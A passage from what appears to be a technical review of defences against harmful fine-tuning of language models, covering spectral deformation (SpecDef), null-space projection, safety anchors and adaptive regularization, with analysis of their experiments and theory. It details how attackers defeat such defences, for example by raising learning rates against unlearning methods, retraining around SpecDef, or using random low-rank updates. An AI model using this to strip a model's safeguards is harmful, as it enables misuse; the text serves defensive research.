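This bound is on the curvature of the network's output, but training depends on the curvature of the loss. The loss Hessian is the sum of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which BECON estimates, and a second term, the output's curvature multiplied by the derivative of the loss. On examples the model already fits, this derivative is close to zero, so the second term is too. Rosati and colleagues therefore assume that fine-tuning starts far from a minimum. The three-weight example suggests that this assumption matters less than it seems. In that example, ab fits perfectly, so the second term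 is zero for a and b, but the curvature still reaches 10,000. All of it comes from the Gauss-Newton matrix, which grows with the square of the rescaling.

### Spectral deformation

Rosati and colleagues call a change to the weights a *spectral reparameterization* if it meets two conditions, for a curvature target c and a tolerance ε that the developer chooses:

- The largest singular value of the new Hessian is at least c.
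- The new function differs from the old one by no more than ε.

The second condition corresponds to stability. Neither condition mentions harmful data, so the definition does not require the model to remain trainable on harmless tasks.

Their construction, *spectral deformation* or SpecDef, works on one weight matrix at a time:

1. Split the matrix into its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ.
2. Multiply the k largest singular values by a large number α. Call the new diagonal matrix Σ̃ and replace the layer with UΣ̃Vᵀ.
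3. Insert a new linear layer, UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ, directly after it.

The two layers multiply to UΣVᵀ, the original matrix. For example, with α = 1,000 and k = 1, the matrix diag(3, 1) becomes diag(3000, 1), followed by diag(0.001, 1). Because there is no nonlinearity between the two layers, this works with any activation function. SpecDef requires no training and no harmful examples, and treating ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds. But it makes the model larger, up to about twice its original size if the developer treats every layer.

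The proof that SpecDef raises the curvature needs a small correction, because it uses the block for the layers on either side of the new pair. That block doesn't change, since it contains the product of the stretched matrix and the inserted one, which is the original matrix. The curvature rises in the block that pairs the inserted layer with an earlier layer, because this block contains the stretched matrix alone. The numerical check on the ReLU network used the correct block.

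### The smallest useful step

Raising the largest curvature a thousandfold would normally only force the attacker to take smaller steps. SpecDef is meant to make even the largest stable step too small to have any effect. Computers store weights with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so adding much less than 0.00000012 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. If every step large enough to change the weights makes training diverge, no learning rate works.

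Rosati and colleagues find this minimum by experiment. They report that many language models fail to train at learning rates below 10⁻⁶, and suggest starting with its reciprocal, α = 10⁶. Smaller values were often enough in their tests.

This minimum depends partly on how long the attacker trains, not only on rounding. In the relearning experiments, learning rates below 10⁻⁶ failed to reach the target within 510 steps, but a longer run might have succeeded. The minimum can also be lower after SpecDef, because stretched weights amplify the effect of small updates, just as a = 100 amplified errors in ab.

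### Most defended language models collapse

The main experiments applied SpecDef to the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In the relearning attack, the developer had first removed hazardous biology knowledge with the unlearning method ELM, and the attacker trained on questions from the WMDP-Bio benchmark. In the harmful fine-tuning attack, the attacker trained on harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset. A run stopped when the model reached 60% accuracy in the first attack or 60% harmful answers in the second, or when its *perplexity* doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a doubling means the model is breaking down.

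The table gives the number of steps before a run stopped, averaged over three seeds, and the number of runs that broke down. Rosati and colleagues evaluated the models every ten steps, so ten is the lowest possible figure.

| Learning rate | Relearning, no SpecDef | Relearning, α = 10,000 | Harmful training, no SpecDef | Harmful training, α = 10,000 | Harmful training, α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
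| 10⁻⁶ | 120 | 13, all broke down | 293 | 13, some broke down | 10, all broke down |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 | 10, all broke down | 96 | 10, some broke down | 10, all broke down |
| 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 10, all broke down | 63 | 10, some broke down | 10, all broke down |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 | 10, all broke down | 40 | 10, all broke down | 10, all broke down |

These models mostly diverged almost immediately, as a linear model does when the step size exceeds 2/σmax, rather than learning slowly. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success for the defence, reasoning that an attacker wants a useful model.

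Where only some runs broke down, the defence seems to have failed in the others. A run that stopped after ten or twenty steps without breaking down must have reached 60% harmful answers, much faster than the undefended model did. Some of these models may also have been damaged, since the classifier used to judge answers sometimes flags garbled text as harmful. With α = 1,000,000, every run broke down and fewer than 5% of answers were harmful on average.

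After a run collapses, the attacker still has the released weights and can try again with a lower learning rate. The language-model experiments covered only the range of rates in which the undefended model learns. This is like running the rescaled three-weight model with a step size of 1/2, seeing it diverge, and never trying 0.0001.

One small experiment did search for a new learning rate after applying SpecDef. It trained a three-layer network to separate two intertwined spirals of points. The best learning rate for the Adam optimizer fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, and accuracy after 1,000 passes through the data fell from 81% to 65%, where guessing gives 50%. This is better evidence that SpecDef slows training, but only for a very small network.

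The results for a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, depended strongly on α. The attacker used LoRA and, without SpecDef, needed between 193 and 580 steps to reach 60% harmful answers. With α = 1,000, some runs at the lowest learning rate still reached the target, and the average run stopped after only 16 steps. With α = 10,000, all runs broke down at all three learning rates.

Before any fine-tuning, SpecDef had almost no effect on the model's abilities, as expected from a change that leaves the function the same apart from rounding. Even with α at one billion, scores on four standard benchmarks, including MMLU, changed by at most one point.

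### Image models and very small learning rates

Rosati and colleagues also tested SpecDef on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from which developers had erased either nudity or the style of Van Gogh. The attacker used LoRA to train the erased content back in. In the nudity test, the attacked model produced nudity in about 119 of 205 images without protection and in 62 with IMMA, the earlier defence for image generators. With SpecDef applied at α = 10,000 to all 48 targeted matrices, it produced none.

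Weaker settings gave little or no protection. With α = 100, between 109 and 123 images contained nudity, regardless of how many matrices the developer treated. With α = 10,000 on only five matrices, 83 images did.

The Van Gogh test shows how much the result depends on the learning rate. Its score compares the defended model's images with those from an undefended model after the same kind of attack. A score near zero means the defended model recovered the style about as well as the undefended one, and a higher score means better protection. The table uses one of the paper's three measures of image similarity.

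| Learning rate | IMMA | SpecDef, α = 10,000 | SpecDef, α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | −6% | 69% | 77% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 7% | 44% | 77% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 61% | 33% | 77% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 52% | −8% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 55% | −9% | 39% |

IMMA protected the model at low learning rates and failed at high ones, as expected of a defence that only slows training. SpecDef with α = 10,000 did the opposite, probably because a stretched model can learn at rates that would be too small for the original, as in the three-weight example. An attacker who lowered the learning rate would have recovered the style. A much larger α prevented this at the rates tested.

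At some of the strongest settings, every image the model produced was completely black, which made it useless both to attackers and to people fine-tuning it for harmless purposes.

### Optimizers that adjust for curvature

An attacker might avoid the limit on step size by using an optimizer that takes smaller steps where the curvature is high. This would work well in the three-weight example, because a separate step size for each weight would let c change quickly while b changed slowly. Rosati and colleagues tried three such optimizers on the relearning task. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each parameter separately. Muon makes its update to each weight matrix the same size in every singular direction.

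Every run broke down with Sophia even at α = 1,000, and with AdaHessian at α = 10,000. Muon did best. At α = 1,000 and its highest learning rate, it reached the target in 140 steps on average, compared with 316 on the model without SpecDef, so a modest stretch made relearning easier. At α = 100,000, all the Muon runs broke down.

The spiral network suggests why separate step sizes do not help much. Its Hessian was small enough to compute in full, and after SpecDef the sharpest curvature was mainly in off-diagonal blocks, which describe how weights in different layers interact. Sophia and AdaHessian do not use these entries. In the three-weight example, by contrast, nearly all the curvature is in the diagonal entry a².

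Newton's method uses the full Hessian, so a large curvature does not slow it directly. Its speed depends on how quickly the Hessian changes as the weights move. Rosati and colleagues argue that SpecDef often makes the Hessian change faster, but their lower bound can be zero or negative, so it does not guarantee this in general. The spiral test is also inconclusive, because Newton's method reached only about 62% accuracy both before and after SpecDef.

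### Earlier defences at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues also ran the relearning attack on ten earlier defences, most of them unlearning methods. The table shows the average number of steps to reach 60% accuracy for six of these and for the undefended model. If a model did not reach 60% within 510 steps, its final accuracy is in brackets.

| Defence | Rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
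|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 510 (56%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 510 (47%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 510 (51%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| GradDiff | 510 (44%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 510 (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest rate, most of these defences look successful. Raising the rate fivefold defeated nearly all of them, though the GradDiff average at that rate doesn't show that one run apparently never reached the target. At 10⁻⁵, every defence in the table failed within about 70 steps. The attack still took three to seven times as long against TAR and GradDiff as against the undefended model. Part of that delay may come from their lower starting accuracy, which was 29% and 23%, compared with 48% for the undefended model.

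Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers filtered hazardous material out of its pre-training data, did better at 10⁻⁵, reaching only 48% after 510 steps. But at 3 × 10⁻⁵ it reached the target in 126 steps.

Rosati and colleagues also found that the earlier defences had not raised the curvature, even unintentionally. The singular values of the defended models' weight matrices were close to those of the original model. When RepNoise, NPO and GradDiff resisted an attack, the harmful gradient was small and the loss barely moved, much like the plateaus that Nguyen and colleagues aim for, but the attacker could still raise the learning rate considerably.

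### Safety without an adversary and security against one

SpecDef is much less effective against an attacker who understands it. Rosati and colleagues prove that such an attacker can restore fast training with an overhead that grows linearly with model size.

The theorem applies to defences that raise the largest curvature through the weights. Rosati and colleagues argue that in a standard network with bounded inputs and well-behaved activation functions, only the weights can raise the curvature without limit, so a defender who relies on high curvature cannot avoid the theorem by changing another component. The theorem does not cover defences that create flat directions for a particular harmful task, but the comparison above gives little reason to expect those defences to work.

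Rosati and colleagues therefore conclude that controlling the speed of training cannot guarantee protection in the security regime, where the attacker is motivated. They suggest exploring instead hardware that verifies what software it is running, and encryption that lets a model run without exposing its weights.

In the safety regime, they see SpecDef as a way to prevent the accidental loss of safeguards, or to stop a model from learning unsafe behaviour that its training happens to reward. But someone who removes safeguards by accident is usually trying to teach the model something harmless, and SpecDef blocks that too. It therefore fails the trainability condition for immunization, and a frustrated user who tries to remove the defence is no longer in the safety regime.

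Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef blocks training on any data, harmful or harmless. They propose tying the stretched singular values to particular kinds of data, and cite Zheng and colleagues as a possible starting point. To build such a defence, the developer would need to identify the directions that harmful training uses and harmless training does not. This would give up one of SpecDef's main advantages, that it requires no harmful data.

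## Keeping safety behaviour during harmless fine-tuning

SpecDef is no use to a provider whose customers pay to fine-tune. Such a provider needs training to change how the model performs the customer's task without changing its refusals. This is possible exactly in a single linear layer, and some defences for language models build on that fact.

### Updates that leave safety outputs unchanged

A linear layer with weight matrix W turns an input vector x into the output Wx. Suppose a customer's example gives the layer the input z, and let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by ΔW = −ηδzᵀ, so the output on any other input x changes by

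ΔWx = −η(zᵀx)δ.

If z and x are perpendicular, the step does not change the model's output on x. The inner product zᵀx plays the same role here as an off-diagonal entry of the neural tangent kernel.

Customers' inputs usually do overlap with the inputs from harmful prompts, so a defence has to remove the overlap. The developer runs the model on prompts it refuses, stores the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and computes C = XXᵀ. If q is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue zero, then ‖Xᵀq‖² = qᵀCq = 0, so q is perpendicular to every stored input. Let P be the projection onto all such directions, which together form the *null space* of C. Then PX = 0, and for any update ΔW at all,

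(W + ΔWP)X = WX + ΔW(PX) = WX.

Projecting the update reduces its effect on the customer's task in proportion to the overlap between the customer's input and the stored inputs. If the only stored input is (1, 0) and the customer's input is (1, 1), the projected update moves the customer's output half as far as the original update would.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this projection in a defence called GuardSpace. It trains two small matrices A and B, as LoRA does, but each layer computes (W′ + BAP)x, where W′ is the frozen part of the weights. Since PX = 0, the layer's output on the stored inputs is W′X whatever values A and B take. To initialise A and B, GuardSpace decomposes WC into singular components, freezes those with large singular values, which matter most on harmful prompts, and builds A and B from those with the smallest. When Llama-2-7B-Chat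 was fine-tuned on school maths problems, its harmful score was 3.6% with GuardSpace and 14.4% with AsFT, the best earlier method in the comparison. Accuracy was 28.0% with GuardSpace and 26.0% with AsFT.

The guarantee also holds for deep networks, even with nonlinear functions between the layers, provided every trained layer has its own exact projection. If the first layer's outputs on a stored prompt don't change, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, so its outputs don't change either, and so on to the last layer.

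What the guarantee covers is narrow, though. It fixes the model's prediction after a stored prompt, which is the first token of the answer. The next token depends on inputs that the prompt alone did not produce. A new harmful prompt has no exact protection unless its inputs lie in the span of the stored ones. Storing more prompts covers more of that span but shrinks the null space. Hidden vectors in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 entries, so a few hundred prompts could supply enough tokens to leave no null space, in which case P = 0 and the adapters learn nothing. A developer can instead keep directions whose eigenvalues are small but not zero. If λ₀ is the largest eigenvalue kept, then

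‖ΔWPX‖² ≤ λ₀‖ΔW‖²,

where the norms add up the squares of all entries. The guarantee is then approximate, and small errors in one layer alter the inputs to the next.

### Why a random update should do little harm

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues against the intuition that, even without a projection, training on an unrelated task is unlikely to disturb refusals. The intuition is based on the many other directions in which a model with billions of parameters can move, and the paper first formalises it as a theorem.

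The paper measures safety by the average log-probability the model gives to ideal answers, and assumes the original model gives every answer its ideal probability. No change to the model can then improve safety, so the gradient of the safety loss is zero at the start. For a small parameter change Δθ, the loss increases by approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix on safety prompts.

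Now let the update have length η and a random direction g among n parameters. By symmetry each coordinate of g has an average square of 1/n, and the average of gᵀFg is therefore Tr(F)/n, where the trace Tr(F) is the sum of all the curvatures. The expected safety loss is

η²Tr(F)/(2n),

plus a term of order η³. Suppose a model has a billion parameters, of which ten directions have safety curvature 100 and the rest have none. A random update of length 1 costs about 0.0000005 on average. An update of the same length along one of the ten sensitive directions costs 50, a hundred million times as much.

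Real fine-tuning does much more damage than the theorem predicts, as shown by the models that lost their refusals after 100 harmless examples. The prediction fails because real gradients are not random but come from the same layers and language that the refusals use. The paper also cites work in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect.

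### Three conditions and a fourth-power law

One explanation is that the harmless task's gradient points partly along sensitive directions from the start. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* focuses on a less obvious possibility, where the first gradient avoids those directions but training drifts into them later. It gives three conditions, which it collectively calls the Alignment Instability Condition. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, A the Hessian of that loss, and P now the projection onto the d most sensitive directions of F.

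- *Low-rank sensitivity:* F has d eigenvalues of at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
- *Initial orthogonality:* ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so the first update barely touches the sensitive directions.
- *Curvature coupling:* ‖F^(1/2)PAg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ, so the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions as training proceeds.

The paper analyses *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with very small steps, where the time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The parameters move with velocity −g(θ), and differentiating once more gives an initial acceleration of Ag. Early in training, therefore,

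θ(t) − θ₀ = −tg + ½t²Ag + terms of order t³.

When Pg is zero, the first term contributes nothing in the sensitive directions and the drift there grows with t². Safety loss grows with the square of the drift, so its leading term is γ²t⁴/8. At this stage, doubling the training time or the learning rate multiplies the safety loss by 16. The paper offers this growth as an explanation for safety failures that look sudden.

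If the first gradient has a small sensitive component, the paper's lower bound on the drift is ½γt² minus both a term proportional to εt and a cubic remainder. The bound is uninformative until training has run long enough for the t² term to exceed the other two combined.

### A convex quadratic does the same

The paper attributes the drift to the curved geometry of a network's parameter space, and writes that with a constant F gradient flow would go in straight lines. A convex quadratic with two parameters, which is not from the paper, shows otherwise. Let the starting point be θ = (0, 0) and let the fine-tuning loss have gradient g + Aθ, with

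g = (1, 0) and A = [[1, 0.1], [0.1, 1]].

Only the second parameter matters for safety, with curvature 100, so the safety loss is 50θ₂². F is constant and the first gradient has no second component, so a check before training would not detect a problem. But Ag = (1, 0.1) has a nonzero second component, so the second parameter initially drifts as 0.05t² and the safety loss grows as 50 × (0.05t²)² = 0.125t⁴.

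| Time t | θ₂ | Safety loss | 0.125t⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.000011 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.47 | 78 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.51 | 1,250 |

The fourth-power formula is already too high by a factor of two at t = 0.5. The parameters eventually settle at the minimum of the fine-tuning loss, −A⁻¹g ≈ (−1.01, 0.10), where the safety loss is about 0.51. The damage from a finished fine-tuning run depends on where that minimum lies, so the fourth-power law does not predict it.

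The example meets the formal condition exactly, with d = 1, λ = 100, ε = 0 and γ = 10 × 0.1 = 1, and γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct value of 0.125t⁴. The rate in the paper's formal corollary is λγ²t⁴, which counts the safety curvature twice because the formal definition of γ already includes it. The rate in the appendix proof does not have the extra λ.

Removing the second component from every update keeps the safety loss at zero throughout, and the customer still gets 99% of the possible improvement on the task. So a fixed projection applied at every step protects against curvature coupling, but a single check before training does not.

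### Where nonlinearity matters

A fixed projection can fail if the sensitive direction changes during training. For example, with the same fine-tuning loss but a safety loss of 50(θ₂ + 0.1θ₁²)², F is the same as before at the start. But as θ₁ moves, the safe region bends away from the line θ₂ = 0, so a projection that holds θ₂ at zero no longer keeps the parameters inside it.

| Final safety loss | Safety loss 50θ₂² | Safety loss 50(θ₂ + 0.1θ₁²)² |
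|---|---|---|
| Check once before training | 0.51 | 2.06 |
| Remove the second component at every step | 0 | 0.50 |
| Recompute the sensitive direction at every step | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row assume very small steps. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* is right that a defence may have to track a moving subspace, but its theorems don't prove this. The main results use the sensitive directions at the starting point. An appendix lets those directions rotate and treats the rotation as a correction that weakens the lower bound. None of the theorems covers a defence that projects every update.

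The paper names GuardSpace as an example of a defence that protects only the starting snapshot. This seems unfair, because GuardSpace applies P in every forward pass. Its constraint is also stricter than removing a few sensitive parameter directions, because it forces each layer's update to have no effect on the stored inputs. If the null space is exact, predictions on stored prompts cannot change, however long training lasts. The paper's warning applies better to new prompts and to approximate null spaces.

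The same kind of example exposes a gap in the fourth-power proof. The quadratic formula for safety loss has an error of order ‖Δθ‖³, which can be of order t³ because the parameters move a distance proportional to t. For small t this is larger than t⁴, so dropping it is not justified. The result is false, for example, when the safety loss is changed to 50(θ₂ − 0.05θ₁²)². All three conditions hold with the same constants, but the terms θ₂ and −0.05θ₁² cancel at order t², and the safety loss grows only as about 0.014t⁶. The law holds exactly in the first-order approximation, where the model's outputs have no curvature. In a real network, that curvature can strengthen the effect, weaken it or cancel it.

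### What the experiments measured

The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* test the first condition and how much moving in sensitive directions weakens safety behaviour. For each weight matrix, the paper estimated F from the gradients on 100 safe answers, randomly projected to 4,096 dimensions. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. This is partly because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, but that limit doesn't explain the steep fall among the largest ones.

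The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. A judge model rated the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, Llama's harmfulness rating rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after 100 maths problems, to 3.65 after bad medical advice, and to 4.51 after openly harmful data. An *overlap score*, calculated by inserting the weight change into the quadratic form defined by F, was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage. However, it did not identify one set of 100 instruction-following examples that other researchers had selected for their ability to break safety, even though fine-tuning on them raised Llama's rating to 3.70. The overlap score also did not track harmfulness under LoRA.

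A provider can compute the overlap score before any safety test, but only after fine-tuning, because the score depends on the weight change. The score would also be high if the first gradient pointed into the sensitive directions, so it can't distinguish ordinary overlap from the delayed drift that the theory describes. The paper did not measure the coupling γ, which it describes as requiring too much computation, and did not check whether safety loss grows with the fourth power of time.

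Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples multiplied the largest safety eigenvalue of one module in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B by 11.2, compared with 1.2 for a model trained on science questions. This is evidence that F is not constant in practice, but it doesn't show that the change in F causes the loss of refusals. Part of the rise may instead result from that loss, because they computed F from gradients on fixed refusal answers, and those gradients grow whenever the model becomes less likely to refuse.

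### Avoiding examples that conflict with safety

A provider could filter the data instead of the updates. Guo and colleagues tested this with Alpaca, a public dataset of harmless instructions and answers. In one method, they ranked the examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient from openly harmful data, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 that matched least. They also tested another team's selection method. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning. Two of the three models had received extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000, and both refused every request in the test before fine-tuning.

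| Starting model | Random 100 | Low conflict, first method | Low conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| Extra training, 256 examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| Extra training, 10,000 examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

In the best case, choosing low-conflict examples lowered the success rate from 83.0% to 54.2%, but most of the safeguards were still gone. In the last row, the second method made things worse, although the text describes its results as following the same trend. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how bad the damage is, but that damage can occur without it.

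The quadratic example would predict this, since the ranking is computed only once, at the original weights. But there are other possible explanations. The 100 lowest-ranked examples may still have had some conflict with safety, and how closely an example matches a harmful gradient doesn't measure whether training on it moves the weights along the sensitive directions of F. To separate these explanations, one would need to measure the conflict again during training and see whether it grows.

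### Small parameter changes can be harmful

Some defences, including Lisa, try to protect safety by keeping the weights close to their original values. The quadratic example suggests that this is unreliable because the safety loss depends on the direction the weights move as well as the distance. A harmless run moves the parameters about 1.02 and raises the safety loss by 0.51, while a move of only 0.9 along the sensitive direction would raise it by 40.5.

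Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, found the same pattern in a language model. They trained it on harmful examples while keeping the weights within a distance of 1 from the original, less than half the distance that harmless training normally covers. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88. Limiting how far internal representations could move failed in a similar way.

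Lu and colleagues also tried an attack that trained only updates of the form baᵀ, with a fixed random vector a. It succeeded in every trial, and they conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in parameter space. This is a good argument against defences that block a few known directions, but not against null-space projection. Such an update changes the output on x by (aᵀx)b, and a random a is almost never perpendicular to the safety inputs. Replacing a with Pa would make the change zero on every stored input.

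Their own defence constrains the model's final hidden state, the vector from which it computes the next token. Before training, the provider records this vector, h_ref, for a few harmful prompts called anchors. Training then adds a penalty to the customer's loss:

λ × average of ‖h − h_ref‖² over the anchors,

where h is the current vector and λ is set to 50. A token's score is the inner product of h with a fixed vector for that token, so keeping h in place keeps the next-token prediction in place.

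A penalty of this kind works in both quadratic examples. Adding 9% of the safety loss to the fine-tuning loss lowers the final safety loss from 0.51 to 0.005 when F is constant, and from 2.06 to about 0.02 in the curved version. It also works in the curved version because it depends on the model's current output rather than on directions measured before training.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 20 epochs on four tasks, with 10% harmful data mixed in. The average harmful score was 70.7 without a defence, 62.3 with Booster, 52.5 with Lisa and 5.7 with the anchors. With the anchors, task accuracy was as high as without a defence. A single anchor reduced the harmful score on sentiment classification from 67.8 to about 6, which they attribute to the final hidden states for different harmful prompts lying close together. When they anchored layer 30 of 32 instead of the last layer,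 the score was 55.9, presumably because the later layers could undo the constraint.

Like the null-space guarantee, the penalty directly controls only the first token of an answer. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this can prevent many harmful answers, but not always enough of them. When they forced damaged models to begin answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the success rate of harmful requests fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for one model, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% for another. The main tests of the anchors used data that was 5% to 30% harmful, so they don't measure how well the method prevents drift when all the data is harmless. The method works only where the provider controls the training loss.

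### Regularizing more when the data looks risky

Penalties can also interfere with the customer's task, so it makes sense to use them only when they are needed. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, propose *adaptive regularization*, which adjusts a penalty during training according to an estimate of risk. For each batch the loss is

(1 − β) × task loss + β × KL,

where KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model. A critic gives each batch a risk score s between 0 and 1, and

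β = βmin + (βmax − βmin)s.

The critic is either another language model that judges the answers or a linear classifier that reads the model's hidden state before it answers. The linear classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

After training on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs without a defence, five models complied with about 97% of harmful requests. With adaptive regularization, they complied with between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to their original rates. With a fixed penalty, they complied with between 4.3% and 14%. The training data in this test contained nothing useful to learn, so a strong penalty on every batch was appropriate.

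Harmless data is a harder case for this design. The KL term compares predictions on the customer's own prompts, and a low risk score reduces the weight of that comparison. If harmless maths training disturbs refusals through shared weights, the loss does not directly measure this. An attack that trained models to act as an "absolutely obedient agent" is closer to this case, because its examples need not contain harmful answers. The method helped less against this attack. For Qwen2.5-7B, compliance was 22.8% without a defence, 20.2% with a fixed penalty and 16.0% with the adaptive one. For Llama-3.2-3B, compliance was lower with the fixed penalty (1.0%) than with the adaptive one (3.5%).

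Goel and colleagues prove several results about a simplified version of their method. One is that varying β with risk is better than any fixed value when examples differ in risk. Another bounds the cost of an imperfect critic. If r is the true risk, β changes by at most L_g for each unit of error in the score, and performance changes by at most L_q for each unit of β. The average loss in performance is then at most

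L_g × L_q × average of |s − r|.

The critic's average error can be small even if it misjudges every harmful example. If 1% of the examples are harmful and the critic scores them all 0 instead of 1, the average error is only 0.01, but every harmful example receives the weakest regularization. Goel and colleagues take the high rank correlation between critic scores and human ratings, at least 0.95, as indirect evidence that the average error is small. But a critic whose scores were always a tenth of the true risk would have a perfect rank correlation, even though it would score an example with a true risk of 1 as 0.1.

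The paper describes its theory as "intentionally stylized" and says that it doesn't cover the full training dynamics of a deep network. The theory assumes a simplified measure of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and assumes that this measure changes smoothly with β. The paper leaves three questions to experiment: whether real hidden states separate harmful from harmless prompts in the required way, whether practical critics rank risks correctly, and how much safety the method preserves. It also acknowledges a result that the theory doesn't fully explain. Lower values of β on harmless data should have made the models more useful, but their scores on general instructions were mixed.

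## Do linear approximations predict what fine-tuning does to language models?

When a single linear layer takes a training step on one input, an exact formula gives the change in its output on another. For a whole network, the first-order approximation gives only an estimate of that change. Several theories of how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour rely on this approximation, so it matters how long it stays accurate.

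### One step on one example

Let f(x) be one of the network's outputs, such as the score it gives a particular token. A gradient step on a training example u changes the weights by Δθ = −ηℓ′∇f(u), where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to f(u). To first order, the output on another input o then changes by

∇f(o)ᵀΔθ = −η K(o, u) ℓ′, where K(o, u) = ∇f(o)ᵀ∇f(u).

The change is the product of the learning rate, the overlap K between the two gradients (the neural tangent kernel) and the error ℓ′ on the training example u. If the model already fits u perfectly, ℓ′ is zero and the model's output doesn't change on any input.

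A language model produces a vector z of scores, one for each possible next token, and turns it into probabilities π. If p is the distribution of the next token in the training data, the usual loss has gradient π − p with respect to z. The scores on o therefore change by

Δz(o) = η K(o, u)(p − π),

where K(o, u) is now a matrix with a row and a column for every token.

The leading error in the first-order approximation is ½ΔθᵀBΔθ, where B contains the second derivatives of the output. This error shrinks with the square of the step size, so the formula is accurate for one small enough step. Predicting a whole run from the starting kernel also requires the gradients ∇f to stay nearly constant as the weights move.

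The two-weight network f = ab from earlier shows the difference. Suppose the target is 1, the loss is squared error and the steps are very small. The kernel is a² + b².

| Starting weights | Kernel at the start | Kernel at the end | Predicted time to halve the error | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.95 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| a = b = 0.1 | 0.02 | 2 | 34.7 | 2.3 |

In the first row, the network starts near the solution, the kernel barely changes and the prediction is accurate. In the second, the kernel grows a hundredfold and training is fifteen times faster than predicted. Malladi and colleagues applied the kernel description to language-model fine-tuning in 2023. The hope is that a pre-trained model resembles the first row, because it has already learned most of what the new task requires.

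### Accurate for small nudges

*When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. It measures whether fine-tuning makes a model forget particular facts. In one set-up, a model learns 320 associations, each linking an invented entity to one of four labels, and then trains on 128 new ones. In the other, a model trains on 256 false statements and could forget true facts about other subjects. Each run tracks 64 protected facts. The main training usually runs for 40 steps, using LoRA and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on random batches.

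A protected fact's *margin* is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely of three alternatives. The median margin in one model was 0.71, which means the correct answer was about twice as likely as that alternative. Margins are checked every ten steps, and a fact counts as forgotten if its margin is below zero at any check.

Su and Zhang build the first-order model by doing one *reference run*, then repeating it with a small nudge to the weights at some step s. The nudges lie along eight directions taken from the margins' gradients. The change in the margin at a later step t gives a vector of response coefficients, q(t, s). They then predict the effect of random combinations of these nudges and compare the predictions with measurements.

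At a learning rate of 0.002, the correlation between predicted and measured changes ranged from 0.974 to 0.998 across 15 tests on six models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Doubling a nudge multiplied its effect by 1.92 to 2.06 throughout the run, where an exactly linear response would give 2. With Adam, this proportionality lasted only about ten steps, which is a serious limitation because Adam is the usual optimizer for language models.

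The test is also easier to pass than the one in the two-weight example, because the first-order model only has to predict how a slightly different run would deviate from the reference run. The reference run itself can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

### Why the predictions of forgetting failed

Su and Zhang used the first-order model to make five predictions about forgetting, preregistered them and tested them on new data. All five failed, some narrowly and some badly. Predicted probabilities of forgetting were off by 0.060 on average, above the limit of 0.05. The model also predicted that changing the direction of added noise would change the forgetting rate by 0.145, but the measured change was 0.032. A statistic meant to rank facts by prediction error correlated with the actual ranking at 0.639 on the original data but at 0.075 on new facts.

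They attribute the failure to how far the weights have to move. They had checked the first-order model in Qwen3-0.6B for weight changes of up to 0.08, where its relative error was already 37%. Making Qwen3-0.6B forget a typical fact takes a change of about 1.4, roughly 18 times as large. Random variation between batches moves the weights by about 0.77 during a 40-step run, so every run leaves the region they had checked, whether or not it causes forgetting.

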